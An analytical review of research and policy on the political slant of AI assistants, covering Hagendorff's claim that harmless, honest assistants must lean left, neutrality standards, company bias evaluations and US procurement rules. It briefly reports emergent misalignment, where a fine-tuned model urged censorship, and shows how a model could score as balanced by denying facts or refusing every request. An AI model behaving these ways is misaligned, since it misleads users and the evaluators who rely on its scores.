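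The harmful answers can be political. In one example from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity". This answer is authoritarian, but it could come from the left or the right. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly measure how often a model behaves badly. They would be more useful here if they also recorded whether its ordinary policy views moved left or right.

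Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the base model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that this spread of harmful behavior differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

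If harmlessness training spreads in the same way, its political effects should be largest on questions that resemble the safety examples. A dataset full of insults to minorities would affect answers about discrimination and perhaps immigration, but have little effect on answers about corporate tax.

Narrow training doesn't always shift a model's politics in the expected direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one version of a model to prefer sports teams from coastal areas and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative lean.

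This is a useful counterexample because the association between the American South and conservatism is about as familiar as the one between compassion and liberalism. It must have appeared often in the model's training text, yet the model didn't adopt conservative positions. A model can therefore learn one trait without adopting another that often accompanies it in human writing. Whether it adopts both presumably depends on how strongly it associates them, and a sports fan may suggest a political outlook less clearly than a human resources consultant does.

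### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would start with several base models and train copies of each on the same general examples. They would then give each copy different preference data:

- comparisons about helpfulness only;
- the same comparisons, plus harmlessness examples about poisons, fraud and self-harm;
- the same comparisons, plus harmlessness examples about insults and stereotypes;
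- the same comparisons, plus an equal number about something irrelevant, such as formatting.

The formatting copies are a control, because training on film reviews and mathematics can also move political scores. If the copies trained on poisons and fraud moved further left than the formatting copies, despite having no political content in their data, that would be the first direct support for the correlation hypothesis. If only the copies trained on insults and stereotypes did, the cause would more likely be the particular harms the developer chose. If the association is real, another set of copies, trained to prefer the harmful answers about poisons and fraud, should move right.

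Afterwards, the researchers would test every copy on policy questions, including crime and abortion, and have people from both parties rate the answers. They would also measure each copy's preference between left and right arguments, before and after the arguments were rewritten to sound equally caring. If the rewriting removed a lean, that would suggest caring language had caused it. Otherwise, a broader change in outlook would be more likely.

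The effect might be small. With 5,000 independent answers from each of two copies of the model, the standard error of the difference in their left-leaning shares is about 1 percentage point, so a shift of 3 points would be detectable. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, so the test would need many different questions. It would also need several training runs for each dataset to allow for chance differences between runs.

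Researchers could already run a cheaper version with OLMo 3, whose training data are public. They could repeat the supervised fine-tuning with the safety collections replaced by the same number of ordinary prompts, then compare the political slant of the two models.

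## Must a harmless and honest assistant lean left?

Hagendorff argues that it must, because of what the aims themselves contain. If that is right, no developer can remove the slant without making the assistant less harmless or less honest. The argument, from July 2025, has five steps:

1. Aligning an assistant means training it to be harmless and honest, as well as helpful.
2. Those aims build care, fairness and respect for evidence into the assistant.
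3. Left-wing positions fit these values better than right-wing positions do.
4. An aligned assistant must therefore lean left.
5. Calling the lean a bias, and trying to remove it, works against alignment.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but a good deal of research on politics and morality bears on these steps.

### The evidence Hagendorff offers

Few people would dispute that alignment includes avoiding harm and telling the truth. Hagendorff argues that these aims carry particular values, citing developers' rules against hate speech and exclusionary content and the lack of any instruction to honour authority or tradition.

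Most of the evidence is for the claim that left-wing positions fit the values better. Liberals score higher on average on openness and on tests of reflective thinking, while Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical and manipulative, is more common on the right. Left-leaning governments tend to spend less on the military and more on schools, and they reduce inequality more. A country is more likely to start an international conflict after its leadership moves from left to right. In the United States, liberal government is associated with longer life expectancy.

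To link this to AI, Hagendorff cites studies that attribute the models' left lean to tuning, as well as reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness. Hagendorff suggests that these reward models moved left because the left accepts the scientific consensus on subjects like climate, but they leaned further left on some other topics than on climate change.

The paper's conclusion is also much stronger in the abstract than in the body. According to the abstract, harmless and honest systems "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". The body says only that the assumptions behind alignment "strongly correlate" with liberal principles and that the lean is a "predictable outcome". The conclusion also omits helpfulness, the aim that most obviously gives an assistant reason to serve both parties. For example, being helpful to a conservative who is writing a speech against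 gun control means helping to make the speech good.

### Average differences between left and right

Averages across people and governments are weak evidence of which side is right on a given question. The strength of a conservative argument about zoning depends on its reasons, regardless of how conservatives score on a reflection test.

Psychologists also disagree about how to interpret the traits. One influential account holds that people adopt conservatism partly to reduce fear and uncertainty. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* defends this account and describes an objection from Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, who say the account devalues principles conservatives hold sincerely, such as loyalty and respect for superiors. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* notes that other critics question whether the reasoning tests on which conservatives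 score lower are valid or relevant.

The findings about governments are mostly correlations. American states that elect liberals also tend to be richer, which could account for some of the difference in life expectancy. The findings also depend on which outcomes are counted. Hagendorff's list includes emissions, inequality and military spending, but not crime, inflation or economic growth. Lower military spending is less harmful only if it doesn't invite an attack.

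Suppose the averages are nevertheless right, and the left has the less harmful position on 12 of 20 contested issues. An assistant that always sided with the left would be wrong about harm on the other eight. If it instead judged every issue correctly, it would side with the left on 12 and still lean left overall. This is probably the best defence of Hagendorff's argument, but it needs evidence about each of the 20 issues, which studies of personality or of whole governments don't provide.

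Even good evidence that a policy does the least harm would not show that an assistant must advocate it to be harmless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, distinguishes between doing harm and failing to prevent it in its absolute prohibitions. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it has no duty to do whatever would prevent one. If harmlessness in politics works the same way, an assistant that presents both sides of a debate about military spending harms nobody, whichever side is right.

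Hagendorff would disagree, since the paper says that efforts to reduce the lean give equal weight to views that can perpetuate harm. That argument is persuasive when applied to a proposal to expel a religious minority, but much less so when applied to a proposal to freeze the minimum wage. Most disputes between large parties are more like the one over the minimum wage.

### Whose harms count?

Conservatives argue from harm as well, but often about different victims.

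| Issue | Harm the left tends to stress | Harm the right tends to stress |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | To women who cannot end a pregnancy | To the unborn child |
| Prison sentences | To prisoners and their families | To the victims of people released early |
| Religious exemptions from discrimination law | To gay customers whom a business turns away | To believers who must act against their conscience |
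| Fossil fuels | To people exposed to a hotter climate | To miners and to households with higher bills |

An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle any of these disputes. The abortion debate, for example, depends almost entirely on whether the unborn child counts as a victim, and that can't be determined from the principles of harmlessness and honesty.

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies showing that the two sides differ in whom they assume to be especially vulnerable. Liberals tend to see some groups as vulnerable and others as invulnerable, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did. Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, told the University at Buffalo that people's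 underlying values "aren't that different to begin with".

Both views of vulnerability appear in the list of values that Anthropic wants Claude to weigh. "Protection of vulnerable groups" is closer to the liberal view, and "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" is closer to the conservative one. A developer who trained only for the first would build in a partisan idea of harm, perhaps without noticing.

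The list also includes legitimate authority, political freedom and personal autonomy. Six months earlier, Hagendorff wrote that authority and free speech were absent from alignment or played little part in it, which is no longer true of every developer. But the list still omits loyalty, purity and tradition, and it doesn't show how much weight each value gets in training.

Other research suggests that liberals and conservatives differ in their values as well as in whom they want to protect. In one of the two experiments in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, conservatives endorsed care more strongly than liberals did when the people needing protection were conservatives. But conservatives still put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than liberals did when the people concerned were political moderates.

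People exaggerate these differences, too. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* asked participants to fill in a moral questionnaire as a typical liberal or conservative would. They got the direction of the differences right but overstated their size. A language model learns partly from what people write about their opponents, so it may learn the exaggerated version. That might help explain why the models Yuan and colleagues tested moved so far left when told to value care.

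Hagendorff could reply that some claims of harm are better than others, and that an assistant shouldn't accept a bad one because it is popular. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly argues that developers should aim for what people want from AI on reflection instead of adding up their preferences. This is a good reason not to treat every opinion as equal. But evidence about how often released prisoners reoffend cannot establish how much a prisoner's freedom is worth compared with a stranger's safety. And the aspirations the paper describes, such as being accurate rather than flattering, don't belong to either party.

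### Does honesty favour the left?

An honest assistant will contradict more Republicans than Democrats on climate change. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* reports that 84% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans accept that human activity is causing it.

Accepting climate science doesn't commit anyone to a carbon tax. A conservative can accept it and prefer nuclear power, adaptation or subsidies for new technology. An assistant can therefore be completely honest about climate change without any political slant.

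Some facts are also awkward for the left. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and most economists think rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. An honest assistant should say so, even to a user who opposes nuclear power or wants rent control.

According to *Genesis or Evolution of Gender Differences?*, many people on the right reject climate science because accepting it means admitting that unregulated markets can cause problems that need state intervention. Liberals could be expected to resist evidence that is equally unwelcome to them, and several studies suggest that they do. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* cites a meta-analysis in which liberals and conservatives were equally biased against information that contradicted their views. In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, liberals' judgements of whether a news item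 was true depended more on whether it suited their side than conservatives' did. *Does truth matter to voters?* did not find stronger motivated reasoning on the right in an Australian sample. It found some initial bias on the left, although the particular politicians in the study may have caused that.

Two groups can be equally biased without being wrong equally often, because people can be as reluctant to give up a true belief as a false one. Fact-checks of American social media suggest that an honest assistant may currently have to correct the right more often than the left, but making those corrections doesn't commit it to the left's policies.

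### A tendency is not a necessity

A single harmless, honest and balanced assistant would disprove the claim that such assistants must lean left, though not the claim that they tend to. The large differences between companies' models already make a fixed lean unlikely. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study which found that models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. Hagendorff could answer that some of those developers care less about harm. But if they care just as much and define harm differently, the slant comes from their definition, which they can change.

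"Left" is also too vague for a claim about what must happen everywhere. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes how Danish researchers tested models with statements from Danish election questionnaires, scoring economic policy separately from questions of freedom and authority. Rules against hate speech clearly bear on freedom and authority, but have little to do with tax rates. Denmark's Social Democrats combine a generous welfare state with strict immigration rules, so it is hard to say whether a harmless assistant should be to their left or their right.

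A model's slant also depends on the language of the question. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models were most left-wing and libertarian in English. In Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian they were closer to the centre or right-leaning, depending on the model. Turkish answers aren't obviously more harmful than English ones. But developers tune their models mostly on English text, so harmlessness training may have had less effect in Turkish.

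The lean also appears outside American politics, which supports Hagendorff's view. Exler and colleagues found it in models' answers to a German election questionnaire. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado had models write policy recommendations for the European Union, and typically over 80% of the assistants' responses contained left-leaning proposals. But Rozado also fine-tuned assistants to take chosen positions on the political spectrum, so tuning can evidently change the lean, although a right-leaning assistant might be less harmless.

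### Is "bias" the right word?

Hagendorff objects to calling the lean a bias because the word implies a departure from neutrality, which is "neither feasible nor desirable" in alignment. Neuman and colleagues reach a milder version of this conclusion. They found that 11 of 12 papers on the subject used "bias" in the title or abstract, and they think the word confuses prejudice, which involves inaccurate or closed-minded judgement, with reasoned differences over which principles matter most. They say debate depends on such differences, and they count the models' lean among them. They write that the lean is "not an error to be corrected" and that it isn't very far left anyway.

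Having a view is different from being intolerant of other views, but even a reasoned lean can be unwelcome in an assistant. Parents would object if a school examiner used the exam to argue for socialism, even if the examiner had excellent reasons for being a socialist.

Any charge of bias also needs a baseline. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) describes a "concerning misalignment" between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American. This makes average opinion the baseline, but average opinion can be wrong. Stray and colleagues point out that questionnaire studies rarely argue that either the zero point or the spread of public opinion is neutral.

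In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) usefully corrects a claim from an earlier co-authored paper. Neuman agrees that bias requires a baseline, but warns that calling the models' output unbiased would make one historical morality the baseline for judging all others. A model that constantly appeals to rights, inclusion and harm reduction may just reflect the professional norms of universities and technology companies.

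In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "bias" with "positionality", a term from feminist philosophy for the social position from which someone speaks. They cite a review of 189 papers on AI bias, 82% of which gave no working definition of "bias". In their account, the training text, tuning, the developer's instructions and the conversation each add a layer to a model's position. Users can then ask who chose each layer and dispute the choice.

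This is more precise about where a slant comes from, but it doesn't establish which positions a general assistant should take. It also supports Hagendorff less than it might seem to. If every model's answers reflect some standpoint, then a left-leaning model's answers do too, and calling that standpoint "alignment" doesn't make it the only acceptable one. "Bias" is still a reasonable word if whoever uses it says what the answers are biased relative to.

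### Rawls's veil of ignorance

Neuman and colleagues also compare the models' outlook to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls proposed that just principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Since they could turn out to be anyone, they would have no reason to favour a particular group.

A language model has no class or sex, and it has learned from the writing of a vast number of people. Neuman and colleagues suggest that it therefore tends to favor the best outcome for everyone concerned, much as someone behind a veil of ignorance would. On this reading, the left lean is roughly what impartial reasoning produces. They add that "we're not quite there yet", because the training text is incomplete and unrepresentative.

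Impartial reasoning doesn't necessarily lead left, however. Neuman notes a result by the economist John Harsanyi, who assumed that people behind the veil have an equal chance of becoming anyone and want the highest expected well-being. Take two policies for a society of three equal groups:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
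| Redistribution | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Harsanyi's chooser picks the free market because its average is higher. Rawls's principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, so it favours redistribution. The numbers are invented, and different ones could make both choosers agree, but not knowing one's own position isn't enough to settle economic policy, because one also has to decide how much risk to accept.

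Another weakness of the comparison with the veil is that a model can sound impartial for several reasons. Neuman lists four: it may reason as Rawls proposed, average the positions in its training text, repeat the views of dominant institutions, or use the language of fairness because tuning rewarded it. The training text also isn't a fair sample, because educated and wealthy people produce more of it, and Neuman warns against treating it as "twenty trillion equally weighted votes".

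Neuman proposes a way to test whether a model is following a moral principle or a conventional political script. Researchers would describe invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, by their size, income, health and exposure to risk, and ask the model to choose between policies. They would then give the groups familiar racial or religious names. If the model's choices changed while the material facts stayed the same, it would be responding to the names. Another version would make a historically dominant group the poorest. A model that followed Rawls would help that group, while one that had learned a conventional political script might not.

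### The case for neutrality

The veil can also support the opposite conclusion. Stray and colleagues use it to argue for an assistant that people on both sides approve of equally. Someone who didn't know whether they would be liberal or conservative would hardly choose an assistant that favoured either side. This seems a better use of Rawls's idea, because the question for a developer is how a shared tool should treat people who disagree, not which side should win.

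Stray and colleagues also argue, drawing on research on mediating conflicts, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They think the public needs some widely used assistants that people of all parties trust, though they don't want every AI system to be neutral and accept that there are good arguments for systems built for activism. OpenAI similarly says that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" because people use it to learn, and that works only if they trust it to be objective.

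Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* warns that biased systems may make it harder for people to form their opinions independently. People may also not want a biased assistant. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall writes that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but that both groups liked neutral answers most.

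Companies may also have less principled motives for seeking neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted its even-handedness as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Such political pressure is a reason to distrust a company's idea of neutrality, but it doesn't refute the arguments for being neutral.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, agree with Hagendorff that complete neutrality cannot be achieved. A moderate view is still political, and staying silent can favour whoever is stronger. They still think developers should approximate neutrality, because it respects people's autonomy and because reasonable people disagree about which view is best. They also acknowledge the risk of false balance, in which an assistant presents a weak claim as equal to a strong one.

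Hagendorff's main objection is that real neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That would be true if an assistant were neutral about everything, including whether slavery was wrong. But a judge, a librarian or a civil servant can have firm moral beliefs and still treat both parties alike, because the job requires it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) presents neutrality as a form of alignment that aims for a fair balance between competing values instead of one perfect answer. On that view, reducing political slant is part of aligning an assistant.

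### What a safe and balanced model would prove

Some evidence suggests that a harmless and honest assistant need not lean left. Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4, whose default answers lean liberal, to write a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Across 20 contested issues, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. The instruction achieved this without retraining the model to give less weight to avoiding harm or being truthful.

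Hagendorff could say that the balanced answers were more harmful because they gave conservative arguments equal space. Stray and colleagues didn't measure harm, so their results can't rule this out. But if "harmless" means refusing to give conservative arguments equal space, a harmless assistant leans left by definition, and we can't infer anything from that about the effects of training against poisons, fraud or abuse.

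A model that was balanced by default and still safe would be stronger evidence. It would show that balance and safety are compatible, but not that training for safety has no political effect, since the developer might have corrected for one. It also would not show that balanced answers are the right ones to give.

It also wouldn't show how the model achieved its balance. A comment on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* points out that a perfectly central score could come from varied views that average out, from consistent centrism or from equivocation. The balance might be shallow too, as in the tuned Llama model that Tam could still push into writing partisan text.

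A developer could also make a model look balanced by having it hedge about climate change or vaccines. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to test the same model for political balance on value questions, accuracy on facts that either party disputes, and refusal of dangerous requests. If several developers tried seriously and each found that improving balance reduced accuracy or safety, Hagendorff's claim of a necessary conflict would look much more plausible.

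## What would an assistant have to do to be even-handed and still prosocial?

Before testing whether an assistant is balanced as well as safe, a developer has to decide what counts as balance. The assistant could reflect public opinion, take no side, present each side's best case, or treat equivalent requests from the two sides alike. Meeting one of these standards often means failing another, and each can conflict with being helpful, harmless or honest.

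### Four standards of balance

Suppose 60% of the public supports the death penalty and 1,000 people ask an assistant whether their country should keep it. To match public opinion, the assistant could say yes to 600 of them and no to the other 400. The answers would be representative as a group, but each user would get a one-sided answer. To take no side, it could decline to answer or just describe the current law. To present each side's best case, it would give all 1,000 people the strongest arguments for both. The rule about matched requests doesn't determine how the assistant should answer. It could tell everyone that the death penalty is wrong and still follow the rule, as long as it wrote equally good speeches for both campaigns.

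Matching public opinion is hard to reconcile with honesty. An assistant that matched Republicans' views on climate change, for example, would often have to deny that human activity is causing it. Matching public opinion would also mean changing answers from country to country and whenever the polls changed.

Taking no side is safer, but it doesn't help a student who needs to understand the arguments. Presenting each side's best case does, though somebody has to decide which views deserve one. Treating matched requests alike works only if the requests are alike. An essay arguing that vaccines cause autism can't be as well supported as one arguing that they don't, so an assistant could make the two equally persuasive only by inventing evidence or leaving it out.

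The Center for Human-Compatible AI argues that an assistant isn't necessarily biased just because people become more liberal after talking to it. If a chatbot's users move towards Joe Biden, the reason matters. Good arguments may have persuaded them, which could be legitimate, or the chatbot may have manipulated them by leaving out key information.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is impossible and doubt that anyone could verify it. Anyone checking an answer would have to predict its consequences or know what the developer intended, depending on which of the two they judged it by. A language model's wording is also partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

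They propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality and rate each on five qualities. Matching public opinion isn't among the eight.

| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | Leaves users in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Say something related without answering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Present all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
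| Label a biased answer as biased | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer consistently across users and topics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mirror each user's politics | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish the system's biases | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offer many systems with different biases | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

According to these ratings, no technique both is safe and leaves users in control. If so, it would be hard to make an assistant that is harmless and also helps people argue for what they believe. But the ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and some seem too general. For example, presenting all reasonable views risks false balance, but it poses little danger when the topic is tax rates.

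Consistency does best, failing only on user control. It comes close to treating matched requests alike, since an assistant would have to discuss Donald Trump and Barack Obama with much the same sentiment. Fisher and colleagues point out that the assistant's individual answers could still be biased.

They recommend choosing the technique to suit the question. An assistant should answer directly when someone asks how to vote or whether people have basic rights, refuse harmful requests, and usually present several views on contested political questions. They tested some older models against this scheme, with GPT-4o classifying the answers. GPT-4o itself refused all 30 harmful questions and presented several views on 99.3% of the political opinion questions. Llama 3.3 refused 70% of the harmful questions and took a side on 8.1% of the opinion questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 17% of the harmful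 questions and took a side on 20.8% of the opinion questions.

Among these three models, the more careful ones were also more balanced. If avoiding harm required siding with the left, we would expect the more careful models to be less balanced. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and a model's classifications of its own answers may be too favorable.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead often failed to give the direct answer the researchers wanted on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Presenting two sides on whether torture is acceptable doesn't make an assistant fairer.

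### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure it

Anthropic's November 2025 test measures even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of matched requests on 150 topics. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair by comparing the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two replies. It separately records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model being tested refuses.

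Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The test conditions differed slightly. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), and Claude's told it to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

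Grok's high score is compatible with its left-leaning rating in Westwood and colleagues' survey, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left on plain policy questions.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model. A higher figure isn't necessarily better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it full of caveats. The overall rate also doesn't show whether one side's essays get most of the caveats. Similarly, overall refusal rates, which ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama, don't show whether a model refuses one side more often.

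Readers may distrust a Claude model's grades of Claude, so Anthropic repeated some of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. None of the three measures covers whether the essays are true, so two essays with equally convincing invented statistics could get full marks for even-handedness.

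OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation looks at single answers. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
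- covering one side when several legitimate views exist;
- refusing without a good reason.

Mirroring a user's politics, one of Fisher and colleagues' eight techniques, would probably count as a fault here.

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says bias is about 30% lower in its GPT-5 models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. A model could therefore look fairly neutral on calm questions and still agree more readily with angry liberals than with angry conservatives.

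Both companies' figures are for 2025 models. Among the 2026 models, GPT-5.5 would presumably fail Anthropic's test if it were given Phan and colleagues' requests for criticism of Christianity and Islam. The LessWrong replication of the Washington Post's test also covered 2026 models, but it was a different kind of test, so its figures aren't comparable with the companies' scores.

### What the companies' rules ask for

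The companies' written rules cover more than these tests measure. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering political opinions. It also wants Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, in a form that people who hold the view would recognise and support. The word "most" lets Claude refuse to argue for, say, expelling a religious minority.

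Anthropic has trained Claude to "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. This contradicts one premise of Hagendorff's argument, that developers give no such instruction. Training on a trait doesn't guarantee the behaviour, though. Anthropic concedes in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that Claude might not always live up to the document's ideals, and it promises to be open about where Claude falls short.

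OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. On politics, OpenAI's principle is that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the user-level rules, which are defaults that users can change. It lists the rules against hateful content and targeted political manipulation separately. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay about immigration, but not for abuse of immigrants.

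OpenAI keeps revising its Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow it. Users can change ChatGPT's tone, but OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says these settings "don't change the facts". That limit seems right, since a conservative and a liberal might reasonably want different essays but not different unemployment figures.

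### What the US government asks for

President Trump's July order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also says developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

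The order names a dogma from only one side, and its two principles, truthfulness and neutrality, can conflict. It counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, but a truthful answer about why black and white Americans differ in wealth may need to discuss research on discrimination. An agency that read the neutrality principle broadly could object to such an answer.

The order's specific ban applies to slant that developers encode intentionally, so it probably wouldn't cover a slant that comes from the training text or is a side effect of training against harm. The order's general demand for neutral tools might still cover it. Developers can satisfy the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. This resembles Fisher and colleagues' idea of publishing a system's biases. Such disclosure lets buyers see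 a slant but doesn't remove it.

The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires them to ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests. As an example of a test method, OMB suggests pairs of prompts on political topics, which Anthropic also uses. But the guidance sets no minimum score. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

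Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave guidance to the department's staff in May. OMB's memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened its contract language. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

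*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the change. The contract lawyer Jessica Tillipman greeted it with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied, because "ideological content" can mean very different things to different people. An official who disliked an accurate answer could call it ideological.

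The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. But the original principles still bind agencies. On October 20, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance is mandatory and gave them template contract language they can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

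GSA's most sensible requirement may be that contractors report within seven days any change that materially increases a model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. A vendor that reduced political bias by making the model less accurate would therefore have to report the change.

### Scoring one matched pair

An invented example shows why these qualities need separate scores. One user asks an assistant for a short speech arguing that the United States should admit more refugees, and another asks for one arguing that it should admit fewer. In the first speech, the assistant describes the security checks refugees go through and the businesses some of them start, then urges the audience to call their senators. In the second, it writes one sentence about the pressure on housing and schools, then three about what refugees contribute.

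A reader might give the first speech 4 out of 5 for quality of argument and the second 2. The first makes no concessions to the other side, and the second makes three. The assistant refused neither request, and neither speech contains a false claim or demeans anyone. If the left–right score is the difference in quality, the assistant is 2 points left of balance.

The developer tries to fix this by producing three new versions. In each cell below, the first mark is for the speech in favour of more refugees and the second is for the one in favour of fewer.

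| Version | Quality of argument (0–5) | Concessions to the other side | Refused | False claims | Demeaning remarks | Left–right score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 / 2 | 0 / 3 | No / No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 left |
| A | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | No / No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 | No / No | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Yes / Yes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

Version A makes a proper case for admitting fewer refugees, based on housing, schools and the cost of resettlement. Version B's speech for fewer refugees is just as forceful, but it claims that most refugees have criminal records and calls them parasites. Its speech for more refugees claims that resettlement costs taxpayers nothing. Version C refuses to write either speech. All three get a perfect score of zero for slant, although B has become less honest and less careful and C has become useless.

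The quality mark here measures only how forceful and well organised a speech is. A grader who also deducted points for false claims would catch some of version B's faults, but not if both speeches lost the same number of points. Adding the marks into one total wouldn't solve the problem either, because the developer would have to decide how many false claims to accept in exchange for a smaller political gap.

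The marks also need interpretation. If the second user had asked for a speech calling for violence against refugees, the assistant should have refused, and helping the first user would not be a sign of slant, because the requests would no longer match. One pair proves very little, since a model's replies vary. A reliable test would need hundreds of pairs, several replies to each request, and readers from both parties.

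### When a perfect score requires errors

A model can score as more balanced on a left–right test by becoming less accurate. Suppose a test has 80 questions about values and 20 about well-established facts that the right disputes more often than the left. An assistant that sides with the left on 40 of the value questions and with the right on the other 40 is balanced on values. If it also gets every fact right, 60 of its 100 answers count as left-leaning.

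The assistant could bring that score down to 50 by denying ten of the facts. Its accuracy on the factual questions would fall from 100% to 50%, and the test would no longer show a bias. It could instead answer the factual questions correctly and move ten value answers to the right, but that would make a balanced assistant conservative on values. The simplest remedy is to leave the factual questions out of the political score and grade them only for accuracy.

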